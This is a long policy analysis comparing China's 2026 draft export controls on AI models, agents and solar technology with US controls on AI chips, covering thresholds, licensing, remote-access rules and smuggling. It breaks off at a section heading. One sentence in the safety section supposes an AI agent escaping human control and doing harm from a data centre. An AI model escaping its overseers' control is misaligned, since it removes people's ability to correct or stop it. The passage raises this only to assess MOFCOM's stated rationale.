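The argument that the draft was a bargaining move rests mainly on what Beijing did a year earlier. MOFCOM announced its rare-earth controls on 9 October 2025, three weeks before Trump and Xi met in Busan. Analysts saw the controls as an attempt to gain leverage in the trade talks, according to Michigan Public's *China curbs rare earth exports, raising stakes before Trump-Xi talks* (2025). Cash, reporting for Reuters that month, wrote that Beijing was "stacking up its bargaining chips".

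If Beijing issued the draft to win a concession from Washington, it succeeded. Hutong Research, a Beijing consultancy, wrote in a note quoted by The Edge Singapore that Beijing had apparently traded a delay of the controls for the suspension of Washington's 50% rule. The consultancy gave no source, but the final terms suspended both the controls and the rule.

Beijing had reasons to want new leverage in October 2026. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) pointed out that the short extension of the truce had pushed tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions into the next round of talks. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times before the September talks, thought that China really wanted access to technology and looser US export controls, and that Washington would concede neither. A restriction that Beijing could offer to relax might have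 improved its position.

No official publicly linked the draft to any of this. MOFCOM's answers to reporters on 16 October don't mention the United States, the truce, the Shenzhen summit or the AI dialogue. That doesn't rule out a connection, since a government looking for leverage would probably describe its new rules as ordinary regulation anyway.

Unlike the 2026 draft, the 2025 controls were final decisions. MOFCOM's order on rare-earth technology took effect at once, and other notices were due to follow just before the tariff truce then in force expired. American negotiators had a deadline and knew that American factories would soon run short of magnets. The 2026 draft has no start date. It exempts API access and would automatically license open-source releases, so most American users of Chinese models would lose little.

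A catalogue entry is also awkward to offer as a concession to one country. China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony applied only to the United States, so MOFCOM could suspend it for American buyers without changing the rules for others, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (Nov. 10)* (2025) reported. The draft, by contrast, applies to every country. Beijing could still promise to favour American applicants when it grants licences, but outsiders would find that promise hard to check.

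On the other hand, the ministries can easily drop or weaken a draft entry in the final text and say they were responding to public comments. The December 2022 draft proposed restricting technology for making solar wafers, the thin silicon slices in solar panels, but the final 2023 catalogue left it out. If Beijing traded away an AI entry this way, neither government would need to admit it.

So far there is no sign of such a trade. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, and Ng listed export controls among the remaining disputes. Nor did Beijing use the draft to retaliate. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Beijing promised countermeasures to the American chip rule. MOFCOM is not known to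 have brought the AI controls into force in response, although the timing was an obvious opportunity because the draft's comment period had closed the day before the rule appeared.

Julian Evans-Pritchard of Capital Economics wrote that the timing of the rare-earth controls "may be opportunistic", but that their main purpose was probably to hold back foreign competitors over the medium term (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Something similar could be true of the 2026 draft, since Beijing was planning AI controls well before the autumn talks.

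### What do the July consultations prove?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne. Later that month the Financial Times reported wider consultations led by MOFCOM. TechRepublic summarised both reports in *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) and said the measures could become part of the next revision of the catalogue.

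MOFCOM has since confirmed that it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, though without naming them or giving dates.

By July, officials were already considering controls on models and chips and had a likely place to put them. The draft therefore cannot have been a response to the September agreements, or to the accusation by US security agencies on 8 September that Chinese companies had copied American models. Its detail also suggests that work started earlier. The agent entries set limits on the number of tools and on reaction time in milliseconds, and officials could hardly have settled 40 entries of this kind in the three weeks after Xi's state visit, one of which was a national holiday.

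The consultations don't rule out a link between the draft and the AI talks. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start the talks, so Chinese officials knew in July that they were coming. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, wrote on 22 July that the forthcoming dialogue was less a sign of easing tensions than of a changing rivalry, in which both governments were tightening control over advanced AI. Beijing may have been preparing the controls and the dialogue at the same time. The consultations also don't explain the publication date, since none of the reports gave a timetable.

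They are most useful for showing what changed between July and October.

| Idea reported in July | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| Limit overseas access to the most advanced models | Leaves access through APIs, websites and apps free |
| Stop foreign users from downloading the weights of the most advanced models | Promises an automatic licence or similar easing for open-source release |
| Bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs | Promises an automatic licence or similar easing for making chips abroad |
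| Limit transfers of AI training data abroad | Restricts or prohibits exports of models trained on sensitive data |
| Watch foreign takeovers more closely, especially of companies that make AI agents | Restricts high-performing agent technology; MOFCOM already requires registration when control of listed technology passes to a foreign party |

Chinese companies would have lost customers, users or chips under the first three ideas, and the draft softened or dropped all of them. TechRepublic reported that companies had warned officials that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad. The idea of controlling foreign takeovers survived. That pattern makes sense if the government wanted companies to sell the use of their technology worldwide without selling the technology itself. It makes less sense if Beijing wanted to pressure Washington, because the ideas it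 gave up would have hurt foreign users most.

One weakness of this comparison is that the July reports described proposals still under discussion, and officials may have raised some of them only to hear the objections.

### Keeping technology out of foreign hands

Cui also defended the draft on grounds beyond routine administration, telling Global Times that some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and that updating the catalogue helps to stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), Cui said that China faced increasingly complex technological competition as its own science advanced. TechRepublic's summary of Financial Times reporting similarly describes the July proposals as a way to keep strategic technology from moving overseas or "falling under Western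 ownership".

For decades China mostly imported technology and had less to protect. That is changing, and recent revisions have tended to add fields where China leads. CSET read the 2025 battery entry as a sign that Beijing was confident of leading the world in that technology. The solar entries in the new draft fit this pattern, because Chinese companies dominate the industry and foreign rivals would need Chinese know-how to catch up. An anonymous Chinese solar executive told Global Times that the policy opens up mature technology while guarding the newest.

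Researchers in China's state institutes were working on how to choose technologies for export limits months before the draft appeared. On 19 March 2026 the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* published a study that set out a selection method and named 63 candidates. The researchers came mainly from outside the Academy of Sciences, from bodies including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

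According to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies*, the researchers began with existing technology lists and patent records. For advanced materials alone they analysed more than 215,000 patents. Experts then judged each candidate on three questions:

- necessity, or how much it matters to China's industry and security;
- feasibility, or how mature it is and whether foreigners have an alternative;
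- impact, or what a restriction would do to innovation, jobs and trade.

The headline's phrase "sanctions list" is misleading. Xianke Peng, the first author, said the work was only an academic exploration and that the government had not adopted it as a basis for export restrictions. The draft's contents support his account. Of the technologies The Star named, the draft covers perovskite solar cells but not electromagnetic catapults, space robots or quantum satellites. The largest AI models would also be poor candidates for restriction under the feasibility test, because American companies offer models that do better on most benchmarks. The study is evidence that Chinese specialists were thinking about export limits by early 2026, but it was not a blueprint for the draft.

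**Meta and Manus.** The Manus case shows the problem that an export rule on agents might solve. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes code and prepares reports. A Chinese start-up launched it in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore a few months later. In late December Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

In January 2026 MOFCOM said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase after a security review of foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from it. It is unconfirmed whether they have fully unwound the deal.

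By the time Beijing ruled on the purchase of Manus, the company had been in Singapore for most of a year. Officials could order the companies to cancel the sale, but the engineers in Singapore would still know how the product worked. Under the draft, a start-up whose agent met the thresholds would need a licence before moving the technology to Singapore, long before a buyer appeared. A control on large models alone would have missed Manus, which ran mainly on models built by others, including Anthropic's Claude. The draft would close that gap by listing agents separately.

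The case also gives China a good reason to require registration. After the July reports, any founder who hoped to sell to an American company had an incentive to move the technology abroad before the rules changed. Registration does not stop such a move, but MOFCOM would learn of it in time to consider using other powers. A government that only wanted a bargaining chip would have had less need for registration.

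No official has named Manus as a reason for the draft, but the timing suggests a possible link. Within three months of the decision to prohibit the sale of Manus, MOFCOM was consulting companies about takeovers in agentic AI.

The draft does much less to stop foreigners from copying Chinese AI than from buying it. A foreign developer could still distil a Chinese model through an API or study its published weights. The draft protects the knowledge behind the product that a published model mostly doesn't reveal, such as how to train the model, coordinate agents, or keep 10,000 chips working together.

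**American restrictions.** Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the draft could be a response to Western countries' "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other key technologies, PBS News reported. Washington's June order on Anthropic's models came weeks before the first reports of the Chinese consultations and may have led Beijing to move faster. But the idea predates the order, since MOFCOM was examining the Manus sale in January and the 63-technology study appeared in March.

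### How much does safety explain?

MOFCOM argues that the controls would keep malicious-code technology from hostile groups and help keep AI under human control. This safety concern is probably genuine. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it withheld the model from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to AsiaOne, the hacking ability of such models worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. MOFCOM's consultations began within about three months of the announcement, so the timing fits the safety explanation as well as it fits the others. But Beijing could both fear others using Mythos as a weapon and want the same ability for itself. An export control serves both aims because it restricts foreign access to the technology without restricting its development in China.

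Safety is the easiest explanation for a few of the 40 entries, including the proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology and the proposed licence for exporting methods of finding software flaws. The clearest example is outside AI. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for genetically modifying dangerous microbes or strengthening their traits by "directed serial passage", according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Serial passage means growing a microbe in one host or culture after another and keeping the variants with the desired trait. A terrorist group could use that knowledge to make a disease more dangerous.

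Safety explains the exemptions for large models less well. Leaving API access unrestricted is defensible on safety grounds, because the developer can monitor requests and cut off a customer who asks for help with an attack. Publishing the weights is riskier, since anyone can then remove the model's safeguards and nobody can take the model back. Yet under the draft, publishing a restricted model worldwide would receive an automatic licence, while installing the same model on one foreign bank's servers would require an ordinary licence. A rule written mainly to prevent misuse would restrict open release more tightly than the bank installation.

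Officials might close this gap by applying the malicious-code ban to general models. If the ban covered a model as good at hacking as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the developer could never publish the weights, but an automatic licence would probably be enough if the model counted only as a very large or capable one. MOFCOM does not specify in its answers how it would classify such a model.

Concern about keeping AI under human control explains the draft even less well. An escaped agent can do harm from a data centre in Hangzhou without anyone exporting it, and the draft contains no rule for testing or supervising AI within China. The ban on exporting agents that serve the defence industry protects state secrets, whether or not those agents are likely to escape control. The solar entries have no connection with AI risk. MOFCOM justifies them by the use of solar technology in space, defence and unmanned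 equipment.

Safety concerns therefore explain some of the entries and much of MOFCOM's language, but not the draft's overall design. Chinese officials use "national security" broadly, to cover both preventing attacks and keeping an industrial lead, so the ministries may not have needed to separate the two aims.

### Why 16 October?

New export controls just before or during Xi's September visit to Washington would have embarrassed both presidents. MOFCOM announced the truce extension three days after the visit, and most Chinese offices closed from 1 to 7 October for the National Day holiday. The draft came out on the Friday of the first full working week after the holiday. The ministries might have chosen that day simply because the text was ready and the visit was over.

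The comment period lasted 30 days, a common length for Chinese consultations, so its end four days before Trump and Xi met needs no diplomatic explanation either. But the officials who chose the publication date certainly knew about the summit. If they had wanted to avoid any appearance of pressure, they could have waited until December and still kept to their usual two-year interval.

The draft also appeared 34 days before the summit, compared with 21 in 2025, which left only enough time to finish a consultation. If Beijing had planned to use the controls to threaten Washington at the Shenzhen summit, it would have done better to publish the draft in August and have a final text ready by November. But an August draft would have soured Xi's state visit, so the later date may have been a compromise between gaining leverage and protecting the visit.

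The final text could provide better evidence. If the ministries weaken or delay the AI entries just as the two governments renew the truce before 10 January, the bargaining explanation will look much stronger. If they adopt the entries largely unchanged sometime in 2027, whatever the state of the talks, the draft's timing probably had more to do with the ministries' own timetable. The 2025 revision took about six months from draft to final text and the 2023 revision about twelve, so adoption could come as late as October 2027.

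## How do US controls on AI chips work?

The United States requires a licence to export AI chips above a set performance level to China, to Chinese companies elsewhere and to several dozen other countries. It applies the same rule to chips made abroad with American technology, which include nearly all advanced chips. Officials normally refuse licences to sell China the best chips, but since January 2026 they have been willing to consider sales of an older one, the Nvidia H200. In November 2026 Washington extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. No US rule specifically restricts the export of model weights. The controls have kept Chinese developers short of computing power, though smuggling, gaps in the rules and Chinese-made chips have eased the shortage.

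### Which chips need a licence?

An exporter first has to work out how fast the chip is. The entry for AI chips on the US control list, numbered 3A090, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) comes down to this:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

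The bit length is how many binary digits are in each number the chip multiplies. Chips typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length gives about the same result for both. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

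Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, the chip behind many of the large models of 2023 and 2024. That figure assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

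Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The rule's second measure, performance density, helps explain why Nvidia chose that number. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could split a fast processor into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and let the customer wire them together. A data-centre chip falls under the entry if it meets any row of this table.

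| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives the chip a density of 2.9. That is just below the limit in the bottom row. With 32 more points of TPP, the H20 would have moved up a row, where 2.9 is far above the limit.

TPP does not measure memory speed. The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second from its memory, more than the H100's 3.35. When a model answers a user, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory rather than calculating, so the H20 is much better at serving customers than would be expected from its TPP. It is much less useful for training, where calculation matters more.

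### Where is the chip going, and who will use it?

A chip above the thresholds doesn't need a licence for every destination. It needs one for countries in certain groups, including a group under US arms embargoes, known as D:5, to which China belongs. It also needs one if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China or another D:5 country, wherever the chip is going. BIS therefore treats a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary much as it treats the parent. For parties on the Entity List, the licence requirement can cover much slower chips too. (The 2025 rule extending that list to half-owned firms remains suspended under the trade truce.)

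A company that needs a licence to export chips may still get one. Officials review some applications case by case, weighing the risks of each sale. They review others with a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal. This applies to most applications to send the best chips to China.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so controls on shipments from the US alone would not cover them. The US government controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to a chip made abroad if it meets the performance threshold and the factory used certain American technology, software or machines to make it. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some of these. If a company in Shenzhen designs its own fast AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs an American licence to send it to Shenzhen,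 even though neither company is American.

Washington can enforce this rule abroad because a factory that ignored it could lose its supply of American machines and spare parts. The rule on advanced chips still applies to every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Controls on chipmaking machines

Washington controls chipmaking machines as well as chips, because a ban on chip sales alone would mostly give China's own chipmakers a protected market. The first large package, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), also required Americans to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. Chipmaking machines need constant attention from their makers' engineers, so this requirement made it harder for Chinese factories to use even the machines they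 already owned.

These rules are aimed at factories that make "advanced-node" chips. As Holland & Knight (2024) set out, the term covers:

- processors made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon;
- flash memory with 128 or more layers;
- working memory whose storage cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or packed beyond a set density.

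In December 2024 BIS added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, mostly for chipmaking equipment and memory, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The package also added two foreign direct product rules, which extended US authority over machines made abroad. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. China's memory makers were well behind the South Korean leaders, so the restriction threatened to leave Huawei with too little fast memory for its processors.

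The Dutch company ASML makes the most important chipmaking machines, and the United States could not control their sale alone. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on some less advanced equipment.

A chip factory can also be deceived about who its customer is. Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon, from TSMC, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP. Huawei's 910C processor uses two dies, so this was enough for up to a million processors.

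Washington responded in January 2025 by requiring factories to presume that any processor they make at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip. To overcome the presumption, a factory now needs a statement from a trusted designer, or evidence that the finished chip has too few transistors to be powerful. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors; an H100 has 80 billion.

### What has China been allowed to buy?

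BIS tightened the rules on chips in 2022 and 2023, and Nvidia designed new products to comply. The Trump administration then tightened the rules further, relaxed them, and later approved a chip that is far faster than the one it had blocked.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips that are fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia later sells China the H800, an H100 with a slower connection |
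| October 2023 | BIS drops the connection test and adds performance density, which blocks the H800. Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | Washington lets sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 resume |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the H200 |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS sets the conditions for H200 licences |

Nvidia told investors that in April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on its H20 chip by informing the company directly rather than by publishing a threshold. The requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory or connection speed, and the stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, after selling $4.6 billion worth of H20s earlier in the same quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

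When sales resumed in July, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary to object. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reported that Moolenaar asked for a new set of rules rather than a return to the ban.

The H200 was a much larger concession. It calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, and its memory is faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that it has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names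 the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely;
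- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

Loveless reports in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that the American government also takes a 25% cut. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. H200 exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial, which suggests that Washington preferred sales it could inspect to sales through third countries.

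According to BIS, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the change by saying that controls should evolve with technology and that H200 sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Supporters of this argument usually say that if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers. Critics reply that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, and that selling it to them gives up the main American advantage. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, but one application can cover many chips.

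US approval did not guarantee a sale. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted on 13 January 2026 that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Newer chips remain off limits. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) listed the B300, then Nvidia's most advanced chip, and the B30A, a weaker version meant for China, as not approved. BIS rewrote much of its chip policy in November 2026 but did not list the H200 terms among its changes.

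### Does any US rule restrict the export of model weights?

No current US rule specifically controls model weights, although one remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for close allies, most other countries and adversaries. It also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The entry excluded open-weight models, but it could apply to weights that a company produced abroad on controlled American chips.

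The entry controlling model weights was meant to stop countries from getting round the chip controls by obtaining a finished model. Anyone who buys or steals the weights can skip training, which is the expensive part. But the entry exempted open weights, so it could protect only weights that developers were already trying to keep secret.

The rule never had much effect. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced it would withdraw the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for eighteen months, so lawyers were unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, in November 2026.

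Washington could still stop a transfer of weights in two ways. First, the general export rules apply to unpublished software and technology, so a developer would normally need a licence to send private weights to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knew would use them to build weapons of mass destruction. The rules do not cover published weights. Second, the government can send an order to an individual company, as it did to Nvidia over the H20 and to Anthropic in June 2026. The Anthropic order was short-lived, but it showed that Washington can restrict a model very quickly without a rule on models.

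### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one. It could, for example, sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data over the internet and download the finished weights. The chips never enter China, and until November no American rule clearly required the data centre to get a licence. On 16 November 2026, BIS published a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later.

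BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has two main parts. The first requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Washington sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

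The second part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators already serving Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Officials will review applications case by case.

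"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, with linked data centres counted as one. That is about 758 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, a common level in training, these chips would take about four and a half months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek-V3.1, and more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Computing power below the threshold is therefore enough for research and mid-sized models, but not for training the largest ones.

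The limit restrains running models less than training them, because a company can serve its users from ten separate data centres, each below the limit, more easily than it can train one model across them. How far that works will depend on the definition of "linked", and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on it before the consultation closes in January. BIS also exempted the recommendation algorithms of shops and social media companies. A data centre could provide ByteDance with chips to rank videos without a licence, but would need one to provide the same number for training a chatbot, and it may have trouble telling which its customer is doing.

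In an unusual step, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The Treasury also leads the American side in the trade and AI talks with Beijing, so the officials behind the rule almost certainly considered its effect on those talks.

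In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Beijing condemned the rule the day after its release. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against common understandings between the two countries. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures, said the rule endangered the stability of chip supply chains, and urged Washington to settle differences through consultation.

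The rule came a month after China's draft, but Washington had been planning it for months and did not conceive it as a response. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that the administration was preparing the rule and might show it to industry in September. China's draft and the midterm elections may each have affected the final timing.

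### How many chips do smugglers get into China?

Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US blocked sales of the H20 chip to China. Estimates like these rely on sellers' advertisements, company records and interviews with traders, so they can miss careful smugglers or count the same shipment twice.

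Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for cases that were detected. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Trump approved H200 sales to China the same day as the announcement. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which a minister said might contain Nvidia chips.

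If the middle estimate for 2024 is right, enough chips were smuggled to equip several leading laboratories, but not enough to replace the lost legal trade, in which Nvidia was selling China billions of dollars' worth of chips each quarter. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without the maker's support. Companies had a safer alternative in renting chips abroad, which was largely legal until November 2026. The new rule restricts some of this renting, which may make smuggling more attractive.

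### Have the controls worked?

The United States aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. There is better evidence for the first aim than for the second.

DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025, and opponents of the controls often cite it. IFP found that DeepSeek had trained R1 and its predecessor V3 mostly on H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had sold legally. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the first threshold was badly drawn, but it is weaker evidence of what a tighter one would have done. It also shows how much a skilled team could do with a few thousand weakened chips, which is a reason not to expect too much of any threshold.

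Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less computation in training. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to new research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

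Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or excuse a weaker product. But Liang was complaining about the controls before DeepSeek was famous, and these statements fit Epoch's estimates that Chinese developers train with far less computation. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so the controls have probably affected the quality of models less than how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

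The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Huawei's plans support the first point. Its September 2025 roadmap put its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, at one thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 8,000. The chip it planned for late 2027 would reach about 16,000, roughly level with the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking hundreds of chips into one machine, which takes far more electricity and far more chips. China has the electricity, but its factories struggle to make the chips.

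The controls have nevertheless given Chinese companies a new reason to buy from Huawei. They preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, because the chips were faster and the companies' engineers knew Nvidia's software. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, though he had an interest in stressing the damage because Nvidia wanted the controls relaxed. US restrictions were also not the only cause, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington reopened sales of it.

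China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national fund for it in 2014, so the controls can't account for all of Huawei's growth. They probably turned a government goal into a commercial need, because a Chinese company that bought Nvidia's chips could no longer be sure of getting the next generation. Washington's repeated reversals have added to that uncertainty. It blocked the H20, released it and then offered the H200, which allowed some chips into China while showing buyers that the supply could stop. A steady ban would at least have kept the chips out, and steady sales would have kept Chinese customers buying from Nvidia.

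The controls also cost American companies money. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value after the government restricted their Chinese customers. The suppliers also became more likely to drop unrestricted Chinese customers. The study covered export controls in general, not only those on AI chips, and the $130 billion reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from what the companies eventually lost.

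## How do China's controls on models compare with US controls on chips?

Both countries set technical thresholds, require licences above them and cite national security as the reason. The US controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get, while China's draft would limit where Chinese AI technology can go and who can own it. The US controls are easier to enforce, because smugglers who obtain a few chips gain only a little computing power, whereas anyone who obtains a leaked copy of a model has all of it. China has borrowed several tools from American law, mainly in a 2024 regulation under which it claims authority over goods in other countries. The October draft leaves out the most aggressive of these tools.

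### The rules side by side

Two separate Chinese export control systems could apply to AI. The catalogue, which the draft would revise, covers technology. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which has applied since 1 December 2024, covers "dual-use items", meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. Each system has its own licence. JETRO's report on the catalogue compares the two.

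| | China's draft | China's dual-use regulation | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Technology, such as model weights, agent methods and chip designs | Goods, technologies and services, mostly from a published list | Chips, chipmaking machines and related technology |
| Threshold | For models: computation, parameters, world ranking or type of training data | Technical specifications in the list | The chip's speed (TPP) and its speed per square millimetre |
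| Who needs permission | Whoever moves the technology out of mainland China | The exporter, and sometimes a foreign company that passes the item on | The exporter, including foreign chip factories, and some data-centre operators |
| Reach abroad | No rule on later transfers between foreign countries | Foreign products with Chinese content or technology, if MOFCOM so decides | Foreign-made chips, if the factory used certain American technology |
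| Main exemptions | API access, apps and public technology; automatic licences for open release | Simple registration for repairs, exhibitions and the like | Slower chips; most friendly destinations |
| Penalties | Fines of one to five times the illegal earnings; prosecution | Fines of up to ten times the revenue; prosecution | Fines of up to twice the deal's value or more; up to 20 years in prison |
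| Stated purpose | National security, preventing misuse, human control of AI | National security and interests, non-proliferation | National security, including slowing China's military use of AI |

The two countries also treat Hong Kong differently. Chinese trade law counts it as "outside" the country, as the translators of the dual-use regulation note, so a company that moved restricted weights from Shenzhen to a data centre in Hong Kong would be exporting them. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the same data centre would need an American licence for its advanced chips.

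American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. China's dual-use regulation has similar wording about Chinese citizens supplying foreign people and organisations. MOFCOM's test for the catalogue is narrower and depends only on whether the technology moves abroad. A Canadian engineer could probably work on a restricted model in Hangzhou without a licence, but taking the code home would be an export.

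The Chinese fines for catalogue breaches are a multiple of what the exporter earned, so they would do little to deter a company that gives its weights away. To punish an unauthorised open release, Beijing would have to rely on criminal law or its other powers over the company. BIS can also punish foreign companies by cutting them off from American technology, which for a chip factory would be worse than almost any fine.

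### One model, four ways abroad

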